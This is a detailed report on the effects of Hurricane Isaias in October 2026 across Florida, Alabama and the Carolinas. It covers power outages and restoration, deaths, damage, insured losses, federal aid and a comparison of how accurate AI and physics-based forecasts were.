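Everett cites a local television report that winds approached 70 mph in south-east Alabama. He doesn't say whether these were gusts, but Rhodes (2026), in *National Hurricane Center downgrades Isaias as 70 mph gusts persist*, describes the inland winds as gusts. That is much more likely, because by 2 am the highest sustained wind anywhere in the storm was 65 mph, and the south-east corner of the state was well away from the centre. The strongest gusts there probably came during the night, since 70 mph would be twice the sustained wind in the 4 am advisory.

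The same part of Alabama had some of the heaviest rain. Bellwood, about 40 miles east of the centre's path, recorded 12.97 inches in 13 hours, the highest total in the Weather Prediction Center's preliminary reports. At 15 to 19 mph, Isaias would have travelled 200 to 250 miles in that time, so the rain can't have come only from the storm's core passing overhead. Bellwood was probably under a long band of rain that reached far ahead of the centre, fed by moist air from the Gulf.

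In its last advisory, the NHC forecast 4 to 8 inches of rain for southern Alabama, the Panhandle and south-west Georgia, with up to 15 inches in places. It forecast up to 10 inches in parts of the southern Appalachians and the coastal Carolinas, with a risk of landslides in the mountains. CBS News' *Hurricane Isaias leaves trail of destruction in Southeast* (2026) described damage from the Gulf Coast to the Carolinas.

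Tornadoes were a threat mainly to the east of the track. Friction slows the wind near the ground there while the air above stays fast, and this difference can make thunderstorms in the outer rain bands rotate. For Saturday, the government's Storm Prediction Center put an area from the Panhandle to South Carolina at level two on its five-level scale of severe-weather risk. At 4 am that day the NHC still expected a tornado risk through the afternoon in the eastern Panhandle, Georgia and the Carolinas. The advisory doesn't mention any tornado that had touched down. A local Weather Service team usually has to visit the damage to confirm a tornado, because straight-line gusts can also flatten trees. The direction the trees fell is often the best clue.

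## Power outages and restoration

At the peak, Isaias left about 950,000 customers in the south-eastern United States without power, most of them in Florida and Alabama. A customer is an electricity account, which may serve a whole household or business, so more than 950,000 people were without power. The two states' largest utilities had restored power to nearly all of their affected customers by Wednesday 14 October, five days after landfall.

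### Why the published totals differ

Outage trackers such as PowerOutage.us count customers without power at a given moment, while a utility's own total usually covers everyone who lost power at any time during the storm. The utility's total can be much larger than the peak number out at once, because crews reconnect some customers before the storm reaches others. When Tropical Storm Gordon hit Alabama in 2018, nearly 75,000 Alabama Power customers lost power, but no more than 31,000 were out at once, according to Alabama NewsCenter's *Alabama Power Has Restored All Tropical Storm Gordon Outages In The State* (2018).

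Reports on Isaias mixed the two kinds of count. In the table, the regional peak comes from *160K customers without power in Southeastern US* (Walton, 2026), and "nearly 900,000" comes from NewsRadio WFLA's *Power Outages Persist After Hurricane Isaias* (2026). The Saturday count for Florida is Governor DeSantis's, reported in *DeSantis* (Sutton, 2026), and the Sunday count is from ABC News' *Some in Florida and Alabama without power as Isaias moves north* (2026). Both Alabama figures come from EconoTimes' *Alabama Power Completes Isaias Restoration After More Than 400,000 Customer Outages* (2026). The total for Florida Power & Light (FPL), Florida's largest utility, comes from *FPL Proposes Temporary Charge for Hurricane Isaias Recovery in 2027 Electric Bills* (Aguilar, 2026).

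| Customers | What the number counts | Area or utility |
|---|---|---|
| About 950,000 | Out at once, at the peak | South-eastern US |
| Nearly 900,000 | Out at once, soon after landfall | Mainly Florida and Alabama |
| Nearly 450,000 | Out at once, Saturday morning | North-west Florida |
| 325,609 | Out at once, at the state's peak | Alabama |
| Nearly 396,000 | Out at once, early Sunday | Florida Panhandle and southern Alabama |
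| About 435,000 | Lost power at any time | FPL |
| More than 400,000 | Lost power at any time | Alabama Power |

At most 325,609 of the 950,000 were in Alabama, so at least 624,000 were elsewhere, far more than Florida's 450,000 on Saturday morning. Florida's count had probably been higher overnight, and other states had outages too. Southern Company (2026), which owns Alabama Power, said on Saturday that its teams were also restoring power in Georgia and Mississippi.

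Another published total, more than 670,000 customers, is lower than the combined Saturday morning count for Florida and Alabama, about 747,000. It may have been taken on Friday night, while the outages were still spreading, or later on Saturday, after the first repairs. It can't be the total number of customers who lost power during the storm, because more than that were without power at the peak.

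The figure of 396,000 customers still without power early on Sunday is also a count at a single moment. Most of them must have been in Florida, because the number in Alabama was down to about 50,000 that afternoon. Chappell (2026), in *At least 4 deaths attributed to Isaias*, gives more than 390,000 "people" for the same morning, but this is almost certainly a count of customer accounts too.

Nobody has published a reliable total for customers who lost power at any point. The figures from FPL and Alabama Power add up to about 835,000, excluding cooperatives, city utilities and other states, so a million is plausible. This estimate is uncertain mainly because Alabama Power hasn't said whether its figure counts customers or outages. If it counts outages, a home that lost power twice is counted twice.

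### Why a Category 2 storm cut off so many

Wind can cut off electricity indirectly by knocking trees onto power lines. Local lines often run overhead beside trees, and a tree that falls across a main line can cut off power to everyone farther along it. Rain makes this more likely by softening the soil around the roots. Southern Company gave the same explanation for many of the outages from Hurricane Sally, which also had 105 mph winds at landfall in 2020.

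The number of outages depends heavily on how much of the network faces moderately strong wind, which a hurricane's category does not measure. Gusts of at least tropical-storm force (39 mph) reached about 84% of Alabama Power's service area, which covers most of the southern two-thirds of the state. A 60 mph gust exerts only about a third as much force on a tree as a 105 mph gust, so it brings down fewer trees per mile. But Isaias exposed many more miles of line to such gusts than to hurricane-force winds.

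The worst damage to the power network was west of the storm's centre. In Florida, it was in Escambia and Santa Rosa counties, where large trees fell on the lines. Alabama Power reported its worst damage in Monroe County and Alabama's Escambia County. The four counties form a strip running inland from the coast around Pensacola. This strip includes Jay, where the storm's strongest gust was reported.

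Hurricane Sally cut power to more than 680,000 Alabama Power customers, according to Alabama NewsCenter's *Alabama Power completes restoration following historic Hurricane Sally* (2020). Isaias, which moved faster and came ashore outside Alabama, cut power to about 40% fewer of the utility's customers.

FPL said its underground lines performed eight times better than its overhead ones, and a later inspection found that none of its reinforced poles had failed. Reports of broken and leaning poles are consistent with that finding, since many poles are not reinforced. The underground lines' better performance may partly reflect their location, because they are more common in newer developments, which may have fewer large trees.

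FPL also credits its "smart grid" with preventing about 138,000 outages. Automatic switches isolate a damaged section of line and feed the rest from another direction. The 435,000 FPL customers who lost power were 84% of those the company serves in the region, which implies a total of about 518,000 customers, of whom only about 83,000 never lost power. If all 138,000 prevented outages were in that region, some must have been for customers who lost power at another point in the storm, or some customers must have been counted more than once.

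Alabama Power estimates that similar technology spared 69,000 customers a total of 11 million minutes of lost service. That averages about two hours and 40 minutes per customer, a modest reduction given that the storm left many homes without power for more than a day.

### Crews sent ahead

On the morning of landfall, Alabama Power announced in a press release, *Ready to Respond* (2026), that its crews were prepared. That afternoon, Everett's *Alabama Power brings in more than 5,700 additional resources from 25 states* (2026) reported that the company was also positioning outside help. The outside workforce grew to more than 6,400 as the storm moved inland, and eventually to more than 7,400 line workers from 28 states.

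FPL had nearly 17,000 workers from 29 states by Monday 12 October (Fernandez, 2026, *Power Restoration in Escambia and Santa Rosa Delayed Until Tuesday by FPL*). That figure dates from almost three days after landfall, so it may include workers who arrived after the storm. Baldwin EMC, a cooperative on the Alabama coast, had nearly 300 contractors and line workers from other cooperatives.

Alabama Power used outage forecasts to decide where to put crews and equipment. These forecasts typically combine the predicted wind with records of power lines, trees and damage from earlier storms. An error in the hurricane's track can therefore leave crews in the wrong district, but moving them is much easier than correcting a mistaken evacuation decision. Crews can drive to another area once the wind drops, and the track's late shift from Orange Beach to Destin was only about 60 miles.

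On Monday, after landfall, Mississippi Power was sending a 150-person team east to Alabama, partly from the Mississippi coast, according to WXXV's *Mississippi Power sends crews to Alabama for Hurricane Isaias Recovery Efforts* (2026). Mississippi would have needed that team at home if Isaias had taken the western track in some forecasts. The team's help came late because Alabama had already restored power to more than 90% of the customers who were without it on Saturday morning.

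### Three days of restoration

In the table, the Alabama counts for Saturday and Sunday come from Everett, and Monday morning's counts come from Reuters' *Factbox-Isaias leaves more than 149,000 Florida customers without power* (2026). FPL's evening figures are upper limits based on the share of its 435,000 affected customers whose power it had restored. That share was over 70% on Sunday, according to Fernandez, and over 85% on Monday, according to Marquez's *Florida Power & Light Achieves Near-Total Restoration in Six Florida Counties Post-Isaias* (2026).

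| Central time | Florida, all utilities | FPL only | Alabama, all utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 10 October, morning | Nearly 450,000 | | 297,684 |
| Sunday 11 October, afternoon | | | 50,800 |
| Sunday 11 October, 10 pm | | Under 131,000 | |
| Monday 12 October, morning | 149,345 | 112,021 | 21,544 |
| Monday 12 October, 10 pm | | Under 66,000 | |

The number of Alabama customers without power fell 83% between Saturday morning and Sunday afternoon, from 297,684 to 50,800. The Sunday count was 84% below the state's peak of 325,609. Both percentages are net changes, so they leave out anyone who lost power and got it back between counts.

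Florida restored power more slowly than Alabama. On Sunday, DeSantis said that crews had restored power to 200,000 customers, less than half of the 450,000 without it on Saturday morning (Harter, 2026, *Hurricane Isaias response*). By Monday morning, the number of customers without power had fallen by about 67% in Florida and 93% in Alabama.

The severity of the damage explains the difference better than a shortage of workers, which is an unlikely cause. FPL had aimed to restore 95% of its affected customers by the end of Monday, but lowered the target to 85% when inspections found more trees on the lines than it expected. It had 17,000 workers, or one for every 26 affected customers, while Alabama Power had one outside line worker for every 54. The two companies may count different jobs, and Alabama Power's figure excludes its own crews, but the gap is large.

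The order of repairs also makes early progress look faster. Utilities generally repair high-voltage lines and substations first, then main local lines, and finally the lines to side streets and individual homes. An early repair may reconnect thousands of customers, while a later one that takes just as long may reconnect only a few homes.

Restoration percentages also depend on the total a company uses. Alabama Power first reported that 267,000 customers had lost service, and later raised the number to more than 400,000. Late Sunday morning, about 31,000 were still without power, which is about 12% of the first total but less than 8% of the second. The company says it had restored about 95% by 36 hours into its response, a figure that is easier to reach with the larger total.

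### Rural cooperatives

Customer-owned cooperatives supply power to much of the countryside in both states. In southern Alabama, the cooperatives Wiregrass Electric and Covington Electric each lost service to about two-thirds of their members. Everett wrote that the cooperatives restored power "just as fast" as other utilities, but his figures support this for only some of them.

By Sunday, Wiregrass Electric had cut its outages by half, from about 18,000 to 9,000. The municipal utility in nearby Dothan cut its outages by 82% over roughly the same period, from 16,700 to about 3,000. Rural networks have fewer customers per mile of line, so a repair usually reconnects fewer people.

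Baldwin EMC did much better. By Sunday morning it had restored power to more than 49,000 meters, about 95% of those that lost it, which implies a total of about 52,000. Sally had cut power to virtually all of the utility's 78,037 customers, according to S&P Global (2020). Isaias's late shift east probably limited the outages.

Based on Reuters counts, about 37,000 of the Florida customers without power on Monday morning were served by utilities other than FPL. Walton County had 17,218 customers without power, although FPL had restored service to nearly all of its own customers there by Sunday night. Most of those still without power in the county were probably members of a local cooperative.

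### The last customers

FPL finished first in the eastern counties, restoring power to almost everyone it could in Bay, Holmes, Jackson, Washington and Walton by Sunday night. It expected to do the same on Monday in Okaloosa, where the storm made landfall. By Monday night, it had restored power to critical facilities and to the schools due to open the next day. The worst-hit parts of Escambia and Santa Rosa had to wait until Tuesday 13 October. During the outages, generator fumes killed a man in Escambia County.

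FPL says it restored power to nearly all affected customers within four days, which would be by Tuesday evening. Alabama Power described its work as substantially complete on Monday night and finished on Wednesday 14 October, which Alabama Power (2026) announced the next day. The company acknowledged that some families in south Alabama might still be without power.

The largest utilities finished work on their own networks on 14 October, but the last household to get its power back probably waited longer. If a falling tree tears the wiring off a house, the owner may need an electrician before the utility can safely reconnect it. Some badly damaged buildings may take months to reconnect.

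On 1 December, state regulators allowed FPL to collect more than $350 million from customers across Florida, including those who did not lose power, to pay for repairs and rebuild its storm reserve (Turner, 2026, *FPL gets OK for Isaias recovery costs*). Under FPL's proposal, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay an extra $3.48 a month throughout 2027, or about $42 in all.

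## Deaths, damage and recovery

By 13 October, officials had linked eight deaths to Isaias, six in Florida and two in Alabama. The only evidence for a ninth, in South Carolina, is one news report. The known causes are falling trees, generator fumes, road crashes and interrupted medical treatment.

### Who died, and how

The first four deaths became public over the weekend after landfall. In Escambia County, Florida, a tree fell on a woman's home and killed her, and a man died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator running in his garage. ABC News reported that four members of his family, aged 4 to 72, also needed treatment, but that the county sheriff expected them to survive. Carbon monoxide has no smell and can seep from a garage into the house even with the garage door open. The usual safety advice is to run a generator outdoors, at least 20 feet from the building.

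In Alabama, a tree fell on a house in Birmingham, more than 200 miles north of Destin, and killed Devolin Webster. His family said he was in bed at the time (Hedgepeth, 2026, *Isaias Made It to Birmingham. The Consequences Were Deadly*). Rescuers got a second person out of the house. A driver also died in a crash involving fallen trees in Barbour County, in the south-east of the state.

On 12 October, NewsRadio WFLA put the total at five, adding one death in South Carolina without giving a name, place or cause. The article summarizes other outlets' reports and is tagged "AI-assisted", so the extra death could be an error. It could also be real, because Isaias's remnants produced tornadoes in South Carolina that weekend and the state counts storm deaths broadly. After a winter storm in January 2026, the South Carolina Department of Public Health (2026) listed road deaths and a heart attack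 among the storm deaths.

Florida's death toll rose from two to six on Tuesday 13 October. Governor DeSantis said the new deaths included one in a car crash at a junction where the traffic signal was out and two among people whose medical treatment the storm had disrupted (Singh, 2026, *Six deaths confirmed in Florida from Hurricane Isaias, governor says*). That leaves one Florida death without a published cause.

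The last column of the table applies the NHC's usual definitions to these reports. It is not an official classification.

| Place | Reported cause | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Escambia County, Florida | Tree fell on a home | Direct |
| Escambia County, Florida | Carbon monoxide from a generator | Indirect |
| Birmingham, Alabama | Tree fell on a home | Direct |
| Barbour County, Alabama | Crash involving fallen trees | Probably indirect |
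| Florida | Crash at a junction with no working signal | Indirect |
| Florida (two people) | Disrupted medical treatment | Indirect |
| Florida | Not given | Unknown |
| South Carolina (unconfirmed) | Not given | Unknown |

### Direct and indirect deaths

The NHC calls a death direct if the storm's own forces caused it. Direct deaths include drowning in surge or floodwater and being crushed by a tree or a collapsing building. Deaths from heart attacks, house fires, electrocution by fallen power lines and most road accidents are indirect. The death in the Barbour County crash would be direct if a tree fell onto the moving car, but normally indirect if the driver hit a tree already lying in the road.

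Of the seven deaths in Florida and Alabama with a known cause, at most three were direct. The other four happened because the storm cut off electricity or disrupted care, and some of these may have come well after the wind dropped.

After an examination, one of Florida's 25 district medical examiners decides whether a death is related to the storm and reports the decision to a state commission staffed by the Florida Department of Law Enforcement (FDLE, 2023). The NHC separately classifies deaths as direct or indirect in its final report on the storm.

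DeSantis's figure of six deaths is best read as a minimum, because it dates from only four days after landfall and no later official count seems to have appeared by early December. Early counts can grow a lot. Four days after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, the commission had confirmed 58 deaths, according to FDLE (2022). By 28 October, a month after landfall, the total was 122, with deaths in ten more counties, according to another notice from FDLE (2022). Ian was a far deadlier storm, so this increase is no reason to expect the toll from Isaias to double.

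### What the deaths can show about the evacuations

None of the seven people with a known cause of death drowned in the storm surge. By comparison, surge caused about half of all direct deaths from Atlantic hurricanes in the United States between 1963 and 2012. The absence of known surge deaths is what one would expect if the evacuations had worked.

However, it is weak evidence that they did work. The surge may have been lower than the 6 to 9 feet in the final forecast, and many buildings on this coast are high-rises or houses on stilts. Drownings are also rare enough that there could have been none by chance. For example, if 1,000 people had stayed in places that flooded, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of drowning (both numbers are invented), one person would die on average, but about 37% of the time nobody would.

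A better test would compare the number of people who stayed in the flooded areas with the depth of the water there. Florida's rescue records might help. State teams carried out more than 600 rescue missions after the storm, according to WFTV's *Hurricane Isaias death toll rises in Florida* (2026), but that total doesn't separate people trapped by water from people trapped by trees. If many were flood rescues inside the evacuation zones, a lot of people had ignored the orders and were lucky to survive.

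Some of the deaths involved dangers that the evacuations didn't cover. Officials drew the zones mainly to protect people from water, but trees killed people in Birmingham and possibly well inland in Escambia County. Ordering everyone under a large tree to leave would be impractical because that would include much of southern Alabama. Sleeping in a ground-floor room away from the biggest trees is a more realistic precaution. Evacuations also can't prevent deaths from generators or at dark junctions after people return home. They can contribute to deaths by interrupting the care of frail patients, but it is unknown whether that happened in either of the two medical cases.

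### Damage along the coast

Destin, the town nearest the landfall, had fairly light damage. ABC News reported that the storm flattened a boathouse there. In Panama City Beach, about 40 miles to the east, it tore away part of a high-rise's facade. On Saturday one worker was sweeping up the building's insulation while others put scattered beach chairs back in place.

In Pensacola, the wind blew the roof off a hotel, and the mayor said the airport "took some damage." The Associated Press's *4 dead from storm as Isaias brings threat of floods* (2026) described hotels and condominiums along the Panhandle losing roofs and parts of their facades.

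Tall buildings near the beach are exposed to this kind of damage because wind is faster higher up and little slows it over open water. Air speeding over the edge of a flat roof also lowers the pressure above it, which pulls the roof upwards. If one edge lifts, the wind gets underneath and can peel off the rest. Rain then soaks the ceilings, wiring and carpets, which can cost more to replace than the roof.

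The damage seems to have been worse in Santa Rosa County, where several of the strongest gusts occurred. An apartment complex in Milton lost its roof. *Gov. Ron DeSantis confirms 2 storm-related deaths in Florida from Hurricane Isaias* (Sutton and Torres, 2026) includes a photograph of a damaged petrol station in East Milton. A photograph Chappell used shows an overturned truck in a flooded car park on Saturday morning at Tiger Point, on the peninsula south of Milton.

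Most of the damage reported on the Alabama coast was fallen trees and power lines, including many in Mobile. One Gulf Shores resident told reporters she was relieved that the storm had been less severe than Sally in 2020.

Several major coastal roads were open by daybreak on Saturday, clear of the fallen trees and power lines that usually block them after a major hurricane. All of Alabama's major roads had reopened by the time Governor Ivey spoke to the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that day. Crews in the Panhandle were still clearing local streets and residential debris on Wednesday 14 October, according to *The Panhandle continues to recover from Isaias as more deaths are reported* (Rohrer, 2026). Florida's transport department was helping with debris in inland Holmes County, on the Alabama border.

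### Damage inland

Isaias also damaged Dothan, a city in south-east Alabama nearly 90 miles from the landfall point. Its mayor, Mark Saliba, wrote that the city had taken "a hit that was surprisingly worse than Michael," Everett reported. This was his impression rather than a measurement, but it could well be true of Dothan. Michael, a Category 5 hurricane, did far more damage overall, but its centre passed to the south-east of the city, which put Dothan on the weaker, left side of the storm. Isaias passed about 65 miles to the west, so Dothan was on its right, where more of the rain fell and loosened the trees.

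In Geneva County, just south-west of Dothan, the danger was flooding. Nearly 13 inches of rain fell at Bellwood. Most of the county's streams drain into the Choctawhatchee River, which crosses the Panhandle and empties into the bay behind Destin. Water from such a storm can take days to move downstream, so a river can keep rising after the rain stops. The number of homes flooded depends on where the heaviest rain fell and how low the houses stand, so it can't be worked out from the rain total.

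The remnants caused more damage in the Carolinas. National Weather Service offices described a "rare and complex" outbreak of severe weather in South Carolina and south-east Georgia, according to Knight's *NWS reports multiple tornadoes over the weekend* (2026). One tornado damaged a mobile home in Allendale County, South Carolina. It was an EF1, the second-lowest of six classes, with estimated winds of 86 to 110 mph. Six tornadoes touched down in central North Carolina on Sunday, according to WSOC-TV's *Hurricane Isaias remnants trigger severe weather across Carolinas* (2026). WPTF's *Isaias remnants cause damage in NC and other parts of southeast* (2026) had counted at least five the evening before and reported flash floods elsewhere in the state.

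### Insured losses

Specialist firms publish loss estimates within days of a hurricane, before most owners have a repair bill. Their models combine a map of the storm's winds and flooding with a database of insured buildings. For each type of building, they estimate the share of its value that a given wind speed or water depth would destroy, then subtract the part the owner has to pay. The result depends heavily on the wind map, which was unusual for Isaias because the highest gusts were west of the centre.

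Verisk, one of these firms, estimated insured losses of $1 billion to $2 billion (Reuters, *Insured losses from Hurricane Isaias could reach $2 billion, Verisk says*, 2026). Two days later its competitor Karen Clark & Co. put the figure at about $3 billion (Rabb, *KCC Says Isaias Insured Losses to Be $3 Billion*, 2026). By 18 October the modellers' estimates had settled between $1 billion and $3 billion (Recamara, *Isaias spared Gulf energy infrastructure*, 2026).

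Florida's insurance regulator had counted 47,000 claims totaling $582 million by 19 October, according to Rabb (2026) in *Isaias*. The trade site Beinsure's article *Hurricane Isaias generated more than 55K insurance claims in Florida* (2026) reported about 55,000 claims on 25 October.

| Source | Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | 13 October | $1–2 billion | Insured onshore property |
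| Karen Clark & Co. | 15 October | About $3 billion | Privately insured wind and surge damage |
| Florida's regulator | 19 October | $582 million | Claims in Florida up to that date |
| Beinsure | 25 October | Up to $4.5 billion | US catastrophe loss estimates |

The regulator's figure is much lower than the others mostly because it covers one state and only the first ten days. Many owners find damage later or wait for a contractor before filing a claim. Beinsure repeated the $582 million alongside its higher count of claims, so the dollar figure was probably out of date by then. Beinsure's upper limit of $4.5 billion is well above Recamara's range and deserves less weight than the two firms' own figures.

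Claims in the regulator's first count averaged about $12,400, which suggests that a typical claim was for a damaged roof or a fallen tree rather than a destroyed house. The total may still include a few very large losses, especially from hotels and condominiums.

The claims also fit the unusual wind pattern. Okaloosa County, where Destin is, and Walton County to its east had together produced fewer claims than expected. Rabb attributes this to the eastern side of the eyewall, which did not have the strongest winds or the most wind claims.

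AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, called Isaias an "earnings event", meaning that insurers can generally pay the claims out of the year's profits without drawing much on their capital. A small insurer with many customers in Santa Rosa County could still be in more trouble than the industry as a whole.

### What the estimates leave out

Owners pay for part of the damage themselves because Florida policies have a separate deductible for hurricanes, often 2% of the insured value. At 2%, the owner of a house insured for $400,000 pays the first $8,000. If the storm did $12,000 of damage, the insurer pays $4,000. If it did $7,000, the insurer pays nothing, and the loss is not counted in insured-loss totals.

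Standard home insurance also excludes flooding. Most homeowners with flood cover buy it through a federal programme, but the Karen Clark estimate covers only private insurance. Many households, particularly inland, have no flood cover. The estimate also omits most of the cost of damage to roads and public buildings, debris clearance and the power companies' repairs.

The NHC used to estimate total damage by doubling the insured loss, which would put damage from Isaias at $2 billion to $6 billion. This method is crude and could give too low a figure for Isaias, because so much of the damage was to trees, power lines and rural counties.

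There seems to be no reliable total for losses to farms, beaches or tourism. Farm losses could be significant, because the storm crossed one of the country's main peanut-growing areas in the middle of the harvest. Farmers dig peanuts up and leave them on the ground for several days to dry, and heavy rain during that time can ruin the crop. Cotton is also vulnerable in October, when the bolls are open and wind can strip out the fibre. Crop insurance and federal farm programmes cover some farm losses, separately from the property losses in the table.

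The timing was better for tourism. October is quieter than summer on this coast, and because the roads reopened early, undamaged hotels could take guests again as soon as they had power and staff. Hotels that lost their roofs may also miss the following spring and summer. Beach erosion is harder to judge from photographs because some of the sand a storm removes settles just offshore and returns over the next few months. Surveyors have to measure the beach and the seabed to determine how much sand is permanently lost.

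### Oil supply

Isaias interrupted offshore oil production but did little lasting harm. Companies normally shut their wells and fly crews to shore before a hurricane arrives, so output falls even if the storm misses every platform. Most of the Gulf's deep-water platforms are off Louisiana, and the storm passed east of the main cluster. The analytics firm Moody's expected output to recover within weeks and said that refineries near the storm had kept operating, according to Recamara.

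Refineries that keep running while offshore wells are shut need another source of crude. The US Energy Department therefore authorised emergency exchanges from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's store of crude in underground salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana. In an exchange, a refiner borrows crude and later returns the same amount plus a little extra, so the reserve should end up slightly fuller. The authorisation doesn't show how much refiners borrowed.

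### Federal and state aid

President Trump approved an emergency declaration for Georgia on Saturday 10 October, having already approved declarations for Florida and Alabama. The Georgia declaration covered several counties, according to WSB-TV's *Federal disaster assistance approved for Georgia counties after Isaias* (2026). An emergency declaration pays for immediate work such as rescue and shelters, with an initial limit of $5 million. Federal money for rebuilding requires a major disaster declaration, which a governor has to request separately.

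WUWF's *President Trump approves disaster declaration for Isaias* (2026) reported that Florida received its major disaster declaration on the evening of Tuesday 27 October, 18 days after landfall. The declaration opened federal recovery funds to 15 counties in the north-west of the state, according to Mendoza's *Florida Secures Disaster Declaration for Hurricane Isaías* (2026). At first, the money was only for public bodies. In Santa Rosa, it would reimburse the county and its towns, while residents were still waiting for a decision on individual assistance, according to Bestor's *Federal aid approved for County, individual assistance pending* (2026).

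By Thursday 29 October, FEMA had approved aid for individuals in eight of the counties: Bay, Escambia, Gulf, Holmes, Okaloosa, Santa Rosa, Walton and Washington (Sexton, 2026, *Trump OKs individual FEMA assistance for eight Florida counties hit by Isaias*). The grants cover temporary housing, basic repairs and other urgent needs. They are capped for each household and don't pay for anything that insurance already covers, so they will rarely restore a badly damaged house to its former state.

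Alabama waited much longer. Ivey requested a major disaster declaration in October and announced its approval on Wednesday 2 December, 54 days after landfall. It covers 23 counties, according to Newsroom America's *Trump Declares Major Disaster in Alabama After Hurricane Isaias* (2026). The federal government will pay 75% of eligible costs, and the counties and state must cover the rest. Because the programme reimburses money already spent, local governments had been paying contractors from their own funds for almost eight weeks before they knew whether they would get any of it back.

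Of the 23 counties, only Baldwin is on the Gulf. The list includes Geneva, Houston (where most of Dothan is), Barbour, and Monroe and Escambia, where Alabama Power had its worst damage. Mobile County and Jefferson County, which includes most of Birmingham, are not on the list. One likely reason is that FEMA compares the cost of the damage with the number of residents, so a populous county needs much costlier damage to qualify.

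Electric cooperatives can claim for fallen lines under the Alabama declaration, and federal taxpayers will cover most of their eligible repairs. Investor-owned companies generally can't use this programme, and FPL is recovering its costs through its customers' bills in 2027.

Alabama households still had no decision on individual aid when Ivey made her announcement. In December, uninsured families in Geneva County were still waiting for help that families in Holmes County, just across the state line, had been able to apply for since October.

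## How accurate the forecasts proved

DeepMind's ensembles forecast the place and time of Isaias's landfall better than any others in the most detailed comparison published by early December. HurriLab, the North Carolina weather company, made the comparison, and Lowry published the results on 16 October, a week after landfall. The NHC does not seem to have released its own forecast errors for the storm yet, but its bulletins give enough information to calculate one, which was slightly larger than usual.

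### HurriLab's three groups

HurriLab scored all the tracks in each ensemble, whereas GDMI is only the average of DeepMind's. The ensembles fell into three groups.

| Group | Ensembles | Forecasts for Isaias |
|---|---|---|
| Best | All current versions of DeepMind's | Landfall closest to Destin, and within a few hours of the right time more than three days ahead |
| Middle | The AI ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA | Much better tracks than the physics-based ensembles |
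| Worst | The physics-based ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA | Landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late, with track errors more than double the five-year average |

The middle group is the most useful for comparing the two methods because ECMWF starts both its AI ensemble and its physics-based one from its own analysis of the current weather, and NOAA does the same with its two. The AI ensemble was much more accurate in each pair, so poor starting data is unlikely to be the main reason the physics-based ensembles did badly.

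From 2020 to 2024, the official track forecast was off by an average of 59 nautical miles (68 miles) two days ahead and 90 nautical miles (103 miles) three days ahead, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. If Lowry's five-year average is the official one, the physics-based ensembles missed by more than 117 nautical miles (135 miles) at two days, a large error at about double the average.

The late landfall probably accounts for much of the track error. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions at the same moment, so a forecast with the right path but the wrong timing can still have a large error. If a simulated storm moved at 10 mph and ran 24 hours late, it would be 240 miles out to sea when the real one came ashore.

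DeepMind's versions scored almost the same, so which release supplied GDMI seems to have made little difference to the track forecast. A 50-member and a 1,000-member ensemble from the same network should also score about the same, because HurriLab's score removes the advantage of size.

None of the three groups includes HCCA or HAFS, NOAA's high-resolution hurricane model. "Physics-based" here refers to two global ensembles, so the result does not cover all physics-based models.

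### The fair energy score

HurriLab's ranking uses the fair energy score, which measures how well a whole ensemble predicted the storm's position at a single time (lower is better). The score is the members' average distance from the storm's true position, minus half their average distance from one another.

For simplicity, suppose the forecast positions from three ensemble members were 0, 30 and 60 km along a straight line, and the storm was actually at 40 km.

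- The members are 40, 10 and 20 km from the storm, an average of 23.3 km.
- They are 30, 30 and 60 km from one another, an average of 40 km. Half of that is 20 km.
- The score is 23.3 minus 20, or 3.3 km.

For a real storm the calculation is the same, with distances across the map.

The subtraction seems to reward members for disagreeing, but without it an ensemble would get its best average score by putting every member at a single central point. Forecasters could then learn nothing about the uncertainty from the ensemble's spread.

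The score subtracts an amount based on how much the ensemble members differ from one another, so members that cluster in the wrong place score poorly. For example, three members at 0, 1 and 2 km are on average 39 km from a storm at 40 km, and because they barely differ, the subtraction lowers their score only to 38.3 km. Lowry describes the score as weighing track error and how closely the members agree. This is a fair summary, but agreement helps only if the members agree on roughly the right place.

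A widely spread ensemble can still score well by chance. Members at 0, 100 and 200 km score a perfect zero if the storm is at 100 km, but 33.3 km if it is at 0 km. The score therefore needs averaging over many forecasts, and a short-lived storm has few.

The "fair" energy score leaves out each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, so HurriLab can use it to compare ensembles of very different sizes. The ordinary energy score includes these zeros. In the first example, they would lower the average distance between members from 40 to 26.7 km and raise the score from 3.3 to 10 km. They reduce the subtracted part by a third for three members, about 2% for 50, and a negligible amount for 1,000.

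DeepMind and ECMWF trained their AI models with scores similar to the fair energy score, and DeepMind's is identical to it when two ensemble members forecast a single number. But DeepMind's training applied the score to individual weather values, not storm positions, and an ensemble can't get a good average score for storm positions without forecasting them well. The AI models also had smaller track errors and more accurate landfall times, and neither measure depends on this formula.

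### One official error, worked out

The National Hurricane Center's official forecast of 4 am Central time on Thursday 8 October is a good one to check because the physics-based and AI tracks were still far apart and the center was leaning towards GDMI and HCCA. Checking it requires two forecast positions from the center's discussion 7 and the actual position from its landfall bulletin.

1. The forecast put the centre at 28.4°N, 87.6°W at 1 pm on Friday and at 31.0°N, 87.6°W at 1 am on Saturday.
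2. Landfall, at 8:30 pm on Friday, came 7.5 hours into that 12-hour gap. At a steady speed, the forecast centre would by then have covered 62.5% of the distance and reached 30.0°N, 87.6°W.
3. The actual centre was at 30.4°N, 86.5°W. That is about 22 nautical miles farther north and 57 farther east.
4. The straight-line distance is the square root of 22² + 57², or about 61 nautical miles (70 miles).

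The NHC counts lead time from the start of each forecast cycle, three hours before it publishes the advisory. The lead time to landfall was therefore 43.5 hours, although the public received the forecast only 40.5 hours before landfall. The last three rows of the table are interpolated from Cangialosi and colleagues' figures for 36 and 48 hours.

| Measure at 43.5 hours | Nautical miles | Miles |
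|---|---|---|
| Official error for Isaias | 61 | 70 |
| Average official error, 2020–24 | 54 | 62 |
| Average official error, 2025 | 50 | 57 |
| Radius of the 2026 forecast cone | 57 | 66 |

The official forecast's error was about 14% larger than the five-year average. It was also larger than the cone's radius, so about two-thirds of the official forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were closer. However, it exceeded the radius only slightly, and the NHC gives positions to a tenth of a degree, so rounding alone could change the calculated error by about five nautical miles. Destin was almost exactly on the cone's eastern edge.

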